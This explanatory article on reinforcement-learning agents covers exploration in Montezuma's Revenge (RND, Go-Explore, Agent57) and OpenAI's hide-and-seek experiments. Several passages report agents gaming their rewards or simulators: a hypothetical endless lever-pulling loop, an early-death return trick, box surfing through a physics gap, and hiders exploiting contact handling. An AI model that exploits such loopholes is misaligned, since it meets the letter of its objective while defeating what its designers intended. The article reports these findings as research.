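# Self-Learning Agents in Games, Mazes and Other Simulated Worlds

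## How an agent learns by trial and error in a simulated world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. The program tries actions without being shown the right one, and those that lead to more reward become more likely. Since the early 2010s, researchers have trained such programs in Atari games, physics simulations with movable boxes and ramps, mazes, Minecraft, and puzzle games without instructions. Many of these worlds require a sequence of actions, such as fetching a key and then opening a door with it. These sequences are hard to learn because most of the actions in them bring no reward by themselves. People who argue about how close AI has come to general intelligence often cite programs that have mastered such a sequence.

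The idea of learning by trial and error is older than the computer. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop, turned a button or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything until some movement happened to open the door, and over repeated trials the useless movements disappeared. One cat took 160 seconds to escape from a box on its first trial and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth.

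In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a mechanical learner called Theseus, a wheeled mouse that searched a maze of 25 squares. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse* describes how it worked. When the mouse's copper whiskers touched a wall, a telephone relay under the floor recorded it, and the mouse turned 90 degrees clockwise and moved on. Once it had searched the maze, it ran to the target in 18 seconds. Shannon had fixed the search method in advance, so Theseus learned only the layout of one maze and had to start again whenever someone moved the walls.

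### The parts of the problem

An agent is a program that observes its environment and chooses actions, which affect what it can observe and do next. The environment is the simulated world, including its rules and mechanisms.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to explain the other terms. The agent starts in cell 3. Cell 1 holds a lever, and cell 5 is an exit that stays shut until the agent pulls the lever. The agent has three actions: left, right and pull. It stays where it is if it walks into a wall or the shut exit, and pulling does nothing except in cell 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving through the exit and no reward for anything else.

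A step is one action and its result, and an episode is one run from the start to the exit or to a time limit. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's cell and whether it has pulled the lever. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into an action or a probability for each action.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

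G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest way out of the corridor takes seven actions: left, left, pull, then right four times. The reward comes on the seventh, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A run with two wasted steps returns 0.9⁸, about 0.43. Discounting therefore favours the short route, although there is no rule about speed. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

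### Finding the first reward

An agent that learns from scratch starts with random network weights and no human examples, so at first it acts more or less at random. Seven random actions have a 1 in 2,187 (3⁷) chance of matching the corridor's solution. For a solution of 20 actions with three choices at each, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes only after a long correct sequence of actions. Until the agent first gets out, every episode returns zero, so an episode that ends in cell 4 with the lever pulled scores the same as one spent walking into a wall.

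Those odds apply only if every action has to be right. In the corridor the agent can retrace its steps, and without a time limit an agent acting at random gets out after 57 actions on average. Long chains of actions become very hard to complete at random when the agent cannot undo a mistake. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) isolates that case in a grid that later papers call DeepSea. The agent drops one row at every step, moving left or right, and reaches the treasure chest in the far corner only if it makes N correct moves in a row. Random play needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, which is about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50 (the paper prints "quintillion", which is a thousand times too large). An agent that seeks out places it has not yet tried needs about (N + 1)/2 episodes, or roughly 25 for the same N.

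Small rewards or penalties along the way can make learning harder. In the version of DeepSea in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), every move towards the treasure carries a small penalty, so until the agent has found the treasure, moving away from it looks best from every position.

Exploration means trying actions or places whose value the agent does not yet know. A common method, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one on a small share ε of steps. *EUBRL* (2025) notes that this kind of random exploration may need exponentially many episodes to learn anything meaningful. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) compared undirected and directed exploration on a grid task called DeepSea. A standard learner with no directed exploration could not get past about 14 rows in 100,000 episodes. A method that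 favours actions with uncertain outcomes solved a grid of 250 rows in 99 runs out of 100, given a million episodes. An agent can therefore learn a long chain of steps, and the need for exponentially many episodes comes from searching it blindly. One way to direct the search in games such as Montezuma's Revenge is to add novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

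### Passing the reward back along the chain

Once the agent has got out, it faces the problem of credit assignment: working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with a table of numbers. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. All entries can start at zero, and after every step the agent corrects one of them:

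Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions a′ available in that state, and it counts as zero if the episode has ended. Adding the reward to the discounted maximum gives a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old entry from this estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. With α = 1, the new estimate replaces the old one. That works in the corridor, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. When results depend partly on chance, a smaller α averages over many outcomes.

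Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 1, and the agent follows the seven-action route. On the first successful run, the first six updates change nothing because every entry they use is still zero. The seventh gives going right from cell 4 with the lever pulled a value of 1. On the second run, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 leads to a state worth 1, so that move becomes worth 0.9. Each further run carries the value back by one more action.

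| Action in the chain | Cell | Lever | Choice | Successful run that first gives it a value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | not pulled | left | 7th | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2 | not pulled | left | 6th | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | not pulled | pull | 5th | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1 | pulled | right | 4th | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2 | pulled | right | 3rd | 0.81 |
| 6 | 3 | pulled | right | 2nd | 0.90 |
| 7 | 4 | pulled | right | 1st | 1.00 |

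After seven successful runs, the start has a value of 0.9⁶, and an agent that always picks the highest entry walks straight to the lever, pulls it and goes straight to the exit. The agent can't exit without pulling the lever, yet that action first receives credit on the fifth run. Discounting also gives useful actions higher values than idle ones. A second pull in cell 1 changes nothing, and its value would settle at 0.66, compared with 0.73 for walking right.

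The agent needs fewer episodes to reach the reward as the values spread. Suppose each episode stops after seven actions and the agent acts at random wherever its entries are all zero. It needs 2,187 episodes on average for its first success, then at most 729 for the second and at most 243 for the third, so most of the episodes come before the first reward. Practical methods also spread the values faster. An agent that stores a successful run and applies the updates in reverse order fills in all seven values from that one run.

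The corridor has so few states that a table can hold them. A game screen can show far too many different images for a table, so deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to estimate the values from the image.

Designers can make a sparse reward denser by also rewarding intermediate goals. The tutorial *Learn Reinforcement Learning (5)* (2019) trains an agent in a small grid of two rooms, where it must take a key, open a door and reach a ball. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each of the three and loses 0.1 for every step. After 2,000 episodes it succeeded about 40 to 50% of the time, roughly as often as in a version with an open gap in the wall and no key to fetch. The tutorial explains that the extra rewards made up for the extra conditions. Starting on smaller grids raised the success rate to 65 to 68%. This is an example of a curriculum, an ordering of tasks so that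 each is within reach of what the agent has already learned.

Rewarding links is risky, though. If every pull of the corridor's lever earned a reward of 0.1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit would do best to stay in cell 1 and pull the lever forever. Endless pulling is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1, while walking out from cell 1 is worth only 0.73.

### Adjusting the policy directly

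Q-learning estimates the value of each action and derives the policy from those estimates, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent plays for a while. Training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. The advantage, A, measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. It is roughly the return that followed the action minus the value that a learned estimator, the critic, had predicted for that state.

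The danger is that one batch of lucky or unlucky episodes pushes the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simple brake, and their method, PPO, has since become, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), one of the most popular of its kind. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

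min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε, which here has nothing to do with random actions, is typically 0.2. Say the old policy chose left in cell 3 with probability one third, and left turned out well. Training on that batch gains nothing by pushing the probability above 0.4. With this brake on, the agent can safely make several passes over the same batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

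PPO's Atari results were more mixed. It learned quickly, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 games. But over the last 100 episodes, ACER, an existing method that was much more complicated to implement, did best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

PPO also learns only from fresh experience collected with its current policy, whereas Q-learning can reuse old steps. PPO does not solve sparse reward either. If every episode returns zero and the critic predicts zero, every advantage is zero, so training does not favour any action over another.

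### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The table of values above has separate entries for cell 3 before and after the agent pulls the lever. An agent that sees only its position cannot tell these situations apart, even though it should go left before the pull and right after it. If it always goes left from cell 3, it never gets out, and if it always goes right, it never reaches the lever. Choosing at random would eventually get it out by luck. To solve the task reliably, the agent needs either an observation that includes the lever or a memory of having pulled it.

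*Learn Reinforcement Learning (5)* describes a trained agent with this fault. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells around itself, and neither its input nor any memory records whether it is holding the key. Over 36,500 episodes, it picked up the key 94.2% of the time and got through the door 88.7%. But it still tended to head for the door before it had the key.

Researchers often test memory in a T-maze. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses one in which the agent receives a cue in the first cell, walks down a featureless hallway of length 10 and must then turn up or down according to the cue.

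An agent sometimes needs to remember more than its last few observations. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) describes a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it, and identical stretches of corridor may require opposite moves. The distance back to the last informative corner varies, so storing a fixed number of recent observations does not help. Storing the corners and junctions, which the agent encounters less often, made learning faster. Many game-playing agents instead use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step and learns what to include in it.

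### Why researchers use simulators, and what they test

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. To compare 11 settings of their algorithm, Schulman and colleagues ran each one 21 times for a million steps, for a total of 231 million steps. A physical machine taking one step a second would need more than seven years to do the same. Simulators run faster than that, and many copies can run at once.

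Simulated worlds are also easy to reset. In the corridor, the agent goes back to cell 3 with the lever up, and Schulman and colleagues could pelt a running humanoid with cubes without having to repair it. Scoring is exact because the program that runs the world stores its true state and can register the moment the agent leaves. A simulator can also supply opponents through self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Some agents learn their own simulator, called a world model, and practise in it.

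A high score in a simulator doesn't always show that an agent can handle new situations. An agent trained only in the corridor could score perfectly by repeating its seven actions in order, without responding to the lever. It would then fail every time if the lever and the exit were swapped. Researchers usually address this by generating many corridors, training the agent on some and testing it on others. A level or game used only for testing is called a held-out task. Success on a held-out task is evidence of transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do or learn another. The Atari scores in the PPO paper are weaker evidence of transfer because the agents played the same games they had trained on.

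Some held-out tests depart further from training than others. New corridors from the same generator still follow the same rules, while *Breaking Habits* (2025) alters the maze. Its agents learn to pick a goal according to a green or purple signal at the start, then face the same maze with a patch of ice in the middle. An agent that responds to the signal has a chance of coping with the ice, but one that has tied its choice to the usual sequence of positions may not.

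### Starting from scratch and starting from a pretrained model

The agents described so far start with no prior knowledge. A pretrained model is a network trained on other data, such as text or video, before it is given the task. A large language model has trained on stories, manuals and game guides in which levers open doors. Suppose that, given a description of the corridor, such a model picks the right action nine times out of ten. It would complete the chain of seven in about 48% of its tries, against one in 2,187 for random play. That advantage would come from its earlier training, because it has not yet learned anything in the corridor.

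Pretraining complicates comparisons of sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. Counting only the episodes played makes a pretrained model seem to learn much faster, because the count leaves out everything it learned beforehand.

The same training method can be used for different kinds of agent. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipped objective as background to its own method for training language models, and the same objective trains robot controllers from random weights. A language model can also play with its weights frozen, in which case it retains what it learns during a game only while the relevant text remains in its context.

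Held-out tests are also harder to arrange for pretrained models. Researchers control every episode in the training of an agent that learns from scratch, so they can be certain that it has never played a given level. They can rarely be as sure that a language model's training text contained no walkthrough of the game.

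## Montezuma's Revenge: finding a reward that random play almost never reaches

Reaching the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game for the Atari 2600, takes far more correct actions than the seven needed in the corridor, and many of the possible mistakes are fatal. From about 2015 to 2021, the game was the best-known test of whether an agent could find a reward it had almost no chance of reaching by accident.

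The agent controls an explorer who starts on a high ledge between two locked doors. A key hangs in plain view on the left of the screen. To leave the room, the agent has to:

1. climb down the middle ladder;
2. jump to a rope on the right, and from the rope to the right-hand ledge;
3. climb down the right-hand ladder to the floor;
4. walk left and jump over a rolling skull;
5. climb the left-hand ladder and jump for the key, which earns 100 points;
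6. go back the same way, past the skull and across the rope, to the starting ledge;
7. walk into one of the doors, which the key opens for another 300 points.

The player loses a life by touching the skull or falling too far. A person looking at the screen guesses what the key is for, but an agent that learns from scratch has only the image and the score, and the score doesn't change until the agent touches the key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) says the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. This room is only one of the 24 that *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) maps in the first level, and the game has three levels.

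### Why DQN scored nothing

In 2015 a team at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. The team trained DQN on each game separately, starting from random weights, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. But on Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare and colleagues measured an average score of 0.02 points after 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play.

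DQN explores with ε-greedy, so it depends on random actions to find the key the first time. But bad luck only partly explains its failure. Burda and colleagues point out that even a random player picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Atari agents usually act on every fourth frame, so in 200 million frames a random player would take 50 million steps and touch the key roughly a hundred times.

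The rest of the problem is credit assignment. Q-learning passes a reward back one action at a time, and the next success may be hundreds of thousands of steps away. Discounting makes this worse, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 300 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its value, compared with 74% for γ = 0.999. When Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, their agent's scores rose sharply. They also note that several later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

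### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a novelty bonus for screens it had rarely seen. In a small world, a program could count the visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count rises. Atari screens almost never repeat exactly, so a plain count would nearly always be zero. The team instead used a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If ρ is the probability of screen x, and ρ′ is the probability the model would give x after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

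N̂(x) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

One more sighting of a familiar screen barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is large. For a model that simply tallies screens, the formula gives back the true count. If 2 of 10 screens so far were x, then ρ = 2/10, ρ′ = 3/11 and N̂ = 2. The agent's bonus was

bonus(x) = 0.05 / √(N̂(x) + 0.01)

A completely new screen therefore earns 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005.

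After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while an otherwise similar agent without it had visited 2. The bonus agent averaged 2,461 points at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

Some of that success came from better credit assignment. The team had also blended the usual Q-learning target with the full return of the episode, which credits a reward to all the actions leading up to it at once. Without the blend, the agent still explored more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon got worse. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues tried a stronger density model in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) and found, to their surprise, that the blended update itself greatly helped exploration in this game.

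The score also depended on how an episode was defined. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, it averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames if an episode lasted until the game was over, but 142.5 if every lost life ended the episode.

### Random network distillation and the noisy TV

Prediction error can also measure novelty. A network trained on the agent's past experience makes larger errors in unfamiliar situations, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus. But if the network predicts the next screen, an agent that finds a television showing white noise will stay in front of it, because no amount of training makes the next image predictable and the bonus never fades. This well-known flaw is called the noisy TV problem.

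Random network distillation, or RND, avoids it by changing what the network has to predict. One network, f, has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce the output of f on the screens the agent visits. The bonus for screen x is the squared error,

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

and the agent trains on the total reward r = e + i, where e is the reward from the game. The output of f has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same screen. The bonus therefore fades as similar screens pile up, even where chance decides which screen comes next.

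Burda and colleagues ran into a version of the noisy-TV problem in the game. They used sticky actions, meaning the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether its next step will take it across. A comparison agent, whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next screen, went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. RND averaged 8,152 points, PPO with no bonus averaged 2,497, and human players averaged 4,753. Most training runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, a little over a year of play, spread over 128 copies of the game.

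Agents could do much of the exploration without the game's reward. When trained on the bonus alone, they consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors because that led to new screens.

When calculating returns, the team included bonuses from later games, since an undiscovered room is still undiscovered in the next game. They counted points only until the current game ended. Otherwise, an agent could increase its return by collecting an early reward, dying and starting again.

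RND often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but rarely completed the level. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, any key fits any door, and each key works once. The agent therefore has to save two keys by passing up two easier doors that would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. Once the trained agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were still rare in its experience.

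### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore, developed at Uber AI Labs, does not use a novelty bonus. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argue that such bonuses suffer from what they call detachment. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, wander by chance into the east maze and explore all of that. Half of the west maze is still new, but the agent has used up the bonus on the path leading there, so it has little incentive to go back.

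*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; final version in *Nature*, 2021) describes a second problem, derailment. An agent that mixes random actions into a long and dangerous route will usually fail before it returns to the edge of what it has explored.

Go-Explore's answer to both is an archive. The program shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image (11 by 8 pixels with 8 shades in the 2018 version) and treats all screens that shrink to the same image as one cell. For each cell it stores a saved state of the emulator, the actions that led there and the score on arrival. It then repeats four steps:

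1. Choose a cell at random, favouring those with few visits. Each cell's weight is 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration steps in which the program has visited it.
2. Return to the cell by loading its saved state.
3. Take 100 random actions from there, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action so that the explorer keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell by a higher-scoring or shorter route, store that route instead.

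The search uses no neural network. It works because saved states keep the progress made so far. Random play needs about 3.5 billion attempts to complete the chain of 20 three-way choices mentioned earlier. If a program could save its place after every five correct actions, it would need about 243 attempts for each block of five, or 972 in total. Go-Explore has no way to identify which cells lie on the right path, so it needs many more attempts than this ideal case, but random actions still have to succeed only over short stretches. In the 2018 experiments, the search found 37 rooms on average and completed the first level in 65% of runs.

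The search produces a list of button presses, which fails as soon as anything in the game happens differently. A later phase, robustification, trains a neural network to play from the screen under sticky actions. Training starts the network near the end of a stored route. When the network does as well as the route from there often enough, the starting point moves further back, until the network can play from the beginning.

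Ecoffet and colleagues gave each network ten routes from ten searches of 2 billion frames each, then trained it for another 10 billion frames. The total was about 30 billion frames, or nearly 16 years of play. The networks averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested with sticky actions and 24,758 for the searches that produced the routes. The team attributes the gain over the searches partly to learning from several routes at once and partly to finer tuning for score.

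The most famous scores came from a version with hand-chosen cells. The researchers wrote small programs that extracted the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys from the screen, and defined cells by those features instead of by a shrunken image. The final network still received only the screen as input. It averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of about 1.2 million. With the usual time limit removed, one agent frequently passed 40 million.

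### The dispute over saved states

The 2018 announcement stated that Go-Explore had solved the game. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, liked the idea of the archive but disputed the claim. The hand-chosen features bothered him least. He thought the saved states mattered far more, because an agent using a method like RND has to survive the entire route each time before it can explore the far end. He cited work on simulated robots in which a wider range of starting positions improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

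Irpan also objected to searching in a deterministic game, where the same actions always produce the same result and a program can memorise what worked. His example was a 2017 Ms. Pac-Man program that replayed its saved route through each completed level. By his reading of its results, this replaying raised the score from 25,000 points to 1 million. Go-Explore's first tests added only a random wait of up to 30 idle actions at the start, while RND had been tested with sticky actions throughout.

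Training the network with noise afterwards, called robustification, might not repair a bad plan either. Irpan gave the example of an archer who can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide target worth 50. A search run without wind would choose the bullseye. Robustification would then have to teach the archer to hit it in strong wind, where the wide target would be the better choice.

These points reflected a disagreement about what the benchmark was for. Few people would complain about how a program beat a chess champion, but Irpan thought Montezuma's Revenge was useful only as a stand-in for other problems. In many of those problems, the agent can't reset the world.

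Lehman and colleagues replied within days by testing their existing networks with sticky actions. The average score fell from 469,209 to 72,543 with hand-chosen cells, and from 35,410 to 19,540 with image cells. Retraining with sticky actions raised the averages to 281,264 and 33,836, both well above the previous best of 11,347. They argued that most practical reinforcement learning would take place in simulators, and that there was no reason to avoid using a simulator's ability to save and reload. But they conceded that RND still held the record for agents that face randomness in both training and testing, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

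In the later paper, Ecoffet and colleagues gave a fuller answer by building a version that never loads a saved state. A network trained with PPO has to play its way back to the chosen cell, in a game with sticky actions from the start. Because distant cells are hard to learn to reach, the network follows the stored route cell by cell, earning a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last. It can then explore by aiming for further cells, which found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. This version averaged 97,728 points.

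| Method | Loads saved states | Hand-chosen features | Sticky actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | no | no | throughout | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, image cells | yes | no | after the search | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | yes | yes | after the search | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore, returning by policy | no | yes | throughout | 97,728 |

That score resolves the objections about saved states and determinism, but this version used the hand-chosen cells. The version with image cells loaded saved states, so each of Go-Explore's results depends on at least one form of help that RND did without. The archive method still does better in the table, but the comparison can't show how much of the gain would remain with neither aid.

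Irpan's archery problem didn't arise in this game, where the networks outscored the routes they had learned from. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that it could arise elsewhere, because some lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat reliably in a random world. They also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and a version with a count-based bonus found none in two billion. Go-Explore learned the task in 99% of 200 runs. So the archive is useful beyond Atari, although the robot experiment again relied on saved states and hand-chosen cells.

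### Agent57: one method for every game

DeepMind's Agent57 had a different aim. Agents that explored well tended to do badly on ordinary games, and the reverse. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, wanted a single method, with the same settings, that would beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Its novelty bonus combines two measures:

i = i_episode × min( max(α, 1), 5 )

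The first term, i_episode, compares the current screen with those from earlier in the same episode and shrinks quickly when the agent revisits a place. The second, α, is an RND error that shrinks slowly throughout training. α can multiply the first term by up to 5 but never reduces it, so the agent keeps moving through the rooms in each new episode even after it has seen them all.

The agent trains on the reward e + βi, where β sets the weight of novelty. It learns 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount factor, and a controller picks one for each episode based on which have recently scored best. The agent can therefore explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another without manual tuning.

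Agent57 averaged 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge, roughly twice the human average. Never Give Up, the agent it was built on, averaged about 19,094, but its scores varied widely between runs and it fell short of the human benchmark on six other games. Agent57 traded some of the score on this game for reliability across the full set. It also needed a lot of training. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Montezuma's Revenge took longer, and the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, DeepMind also tested Agent57 under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

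*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needed fewer frames of training. In the game Alien, for instance, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion.

### The game in 2025 and 2026

Montezuma's Revenge is no longer much of a test for agents that learn from scratch, because a network has passed the human record and the game's rooms never change. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning environments and describe a shift away from high scores in deterministic games. Researchers have moved towards open-ended exploration and worlds that a program generates afresh, such as Craftax.

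The game is still used as a small test of planning, often with a language model involved. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the first room, where an agent can earn at most 400 points. The researchers describe the room to a planner with five facts: whether the explorer is at the middle ladder, the left ladder, the right ladder or the right-hand door, and whether it has the key. Because these facts are supplied, the agent can make a few short trips between named places instead of a long blind search.

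*Mind-Studio* (2026) uses the game to test world models written as runnable code. It divides the task into eight milestones, including crossing the rope, obtaining the key and unlocking the door, and gives credit for each one the agent completes in order in the real game. An agent that crosses the rope and then dies gets partial credit, though its game score would be zero.

In *TextAtari* (2025), language models play 23 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from text descriptions. The title gives the length of play as 100,000 frames, fewer than random play usually needs to touch the key once. A model that scored within that limit would probably be relying on text it was trained on, since players have been writing walkthroughs of the game for decades.

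## Hide-and-seek: learning to use boxes and ramps by competing

When learning agents compete, the difficulty keeps changing because each side's opponents improve too, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge, whose designers fixed the difficulty of its rooms in 1984. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used this effect to get agents to handle boxes and ramps without rewarding them for it (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They trained two teams from scratch to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. After 100 million games, the hiders were building shelters and the seekers were using ramps to climb in.

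### The rules of the game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains movable boxes and ramps, along with fixed walls and rooms that the program generates anew for each episode. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of those steps, each hider earns 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker earns −56, before discounting. Agents also lose points for straying far outside the play area. They earn nothing for touching, moving or locking an object.

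An agent can move and turn, grab an object, and lock an object in place, all at the same time. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp. Each agent receives the positions and velocities of the objects and agents that are in front of it and in its line of sight, and a range sensor measures the distances around it. It doesn't receive an image of the arena.

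Rewards in this game are frequent. A hider scores two points more on a step when its team is hidden than on a step when it is seen, so a box that happens to block a seeker's view for ten steps raises the hider's return by 20. The hiders can therefore learn from half-finished shelters, whereas the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge earned nothing until it touched the key.

### How opponents produce a curriculum

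Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and self-play. All the agents shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations and memory. During training, the critic that predicted their returns received information about the whole arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agents. When the researchers limited the critic to what each agent could see, learning stalled at the third of the six stages described below.

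Self-play matches an agent with opponents of about its own strength, so it faces easy moves at first and harder ones only as both players improve. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, uses this to explain why the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, trained in days. AlphaGo, which also learned from a database of games, had needed weeks or months.

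In hide-and-seek, the opponents also change which skills are worth learning. A ramp is useless to a seeker while the hiders are running about in the open. Once the hiders have shut themselves in, the seeker can see them only by using the ramp to climb over the wall. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, a curriculum that the agents create for one another.

Self-play does not always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again to beat scissors. Agents in self-play can cycle in the same way and forget how to beat earlier opponents. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains agents against a mixture of their past versions.

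The reward alone can't show whether the agents are making progress, because one team's gain is the other's loss. A flat score could mean that both teams are improving equally or that neither is improving. The researchers therefore also had to look at what the agents were doing with the objects.

### The six stages

The episode counts below are approximate totals since the start of training. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (November 2019).

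| Stage | Team that changes | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | running away and chasing | from the start |
| 2 | hiders | building shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | seekers | climbing in with a ramp | 100 million |
| 4 | hiders | locking the ramps out of reach | 110 million |
| 5 | seekers | "surfing" on boxes | 380 million |
| 6 | hiders | locking every box | 458 million |

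The hiders build a shelter during the preparation phase by dragging boxes into doorways or against walls and locking them there. The phase lasts only 96 steps, so they divide the work. To get in, a seeker has to find a ramp, drag it to the shelter wall, climb it and jump inside. The ramps were in the arena from the start, but the seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn this.

After only about 10 million more episodes, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building their shelter. The researchers thought the game would develop no further, according to Quanta Magazine. But about 270 million episodes later, the seekers began bringing boxes to the locked ramps, climbing onto the boxes and riding them across the arena. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

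With the default setting, training took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion frames) to reach stage four, somewhat more episodes than the timeline above suggests. The network had only 1.6 million parameters, so most of the computation went into generating experience.

Batch size, the amount of experience used in each training update, affected whether the agents reached stage four. OpenAI reports in its post about the work that agents trained with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached it in the episodes allowed. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches shortened training time but had little effect on the number of episodes needed. The small batches may have failed because they contained few games in which a rare strategy had worked.

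The agents also went through fewer of the stages when Baker and colleagues randomised less of the arena from one episode to the next. In a simpler version with one room in a corner of the arena, the sequence ended with ramp defence.

### Box surfing and other gaps in the physics

A seeker in hide-and-seek can stand on a box, grab it, and take it along as it moves. This works because the simulator applies a force directly to the agent's body, so the agent can move without pushing against anything, even when it isn't on the ground. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along by its edges, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out.

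The researchers had not planned for this. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other behaviours that surprised them:

- In rare cases, before there was a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.
- Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by exploiting the way the simulator handles contact between objects.
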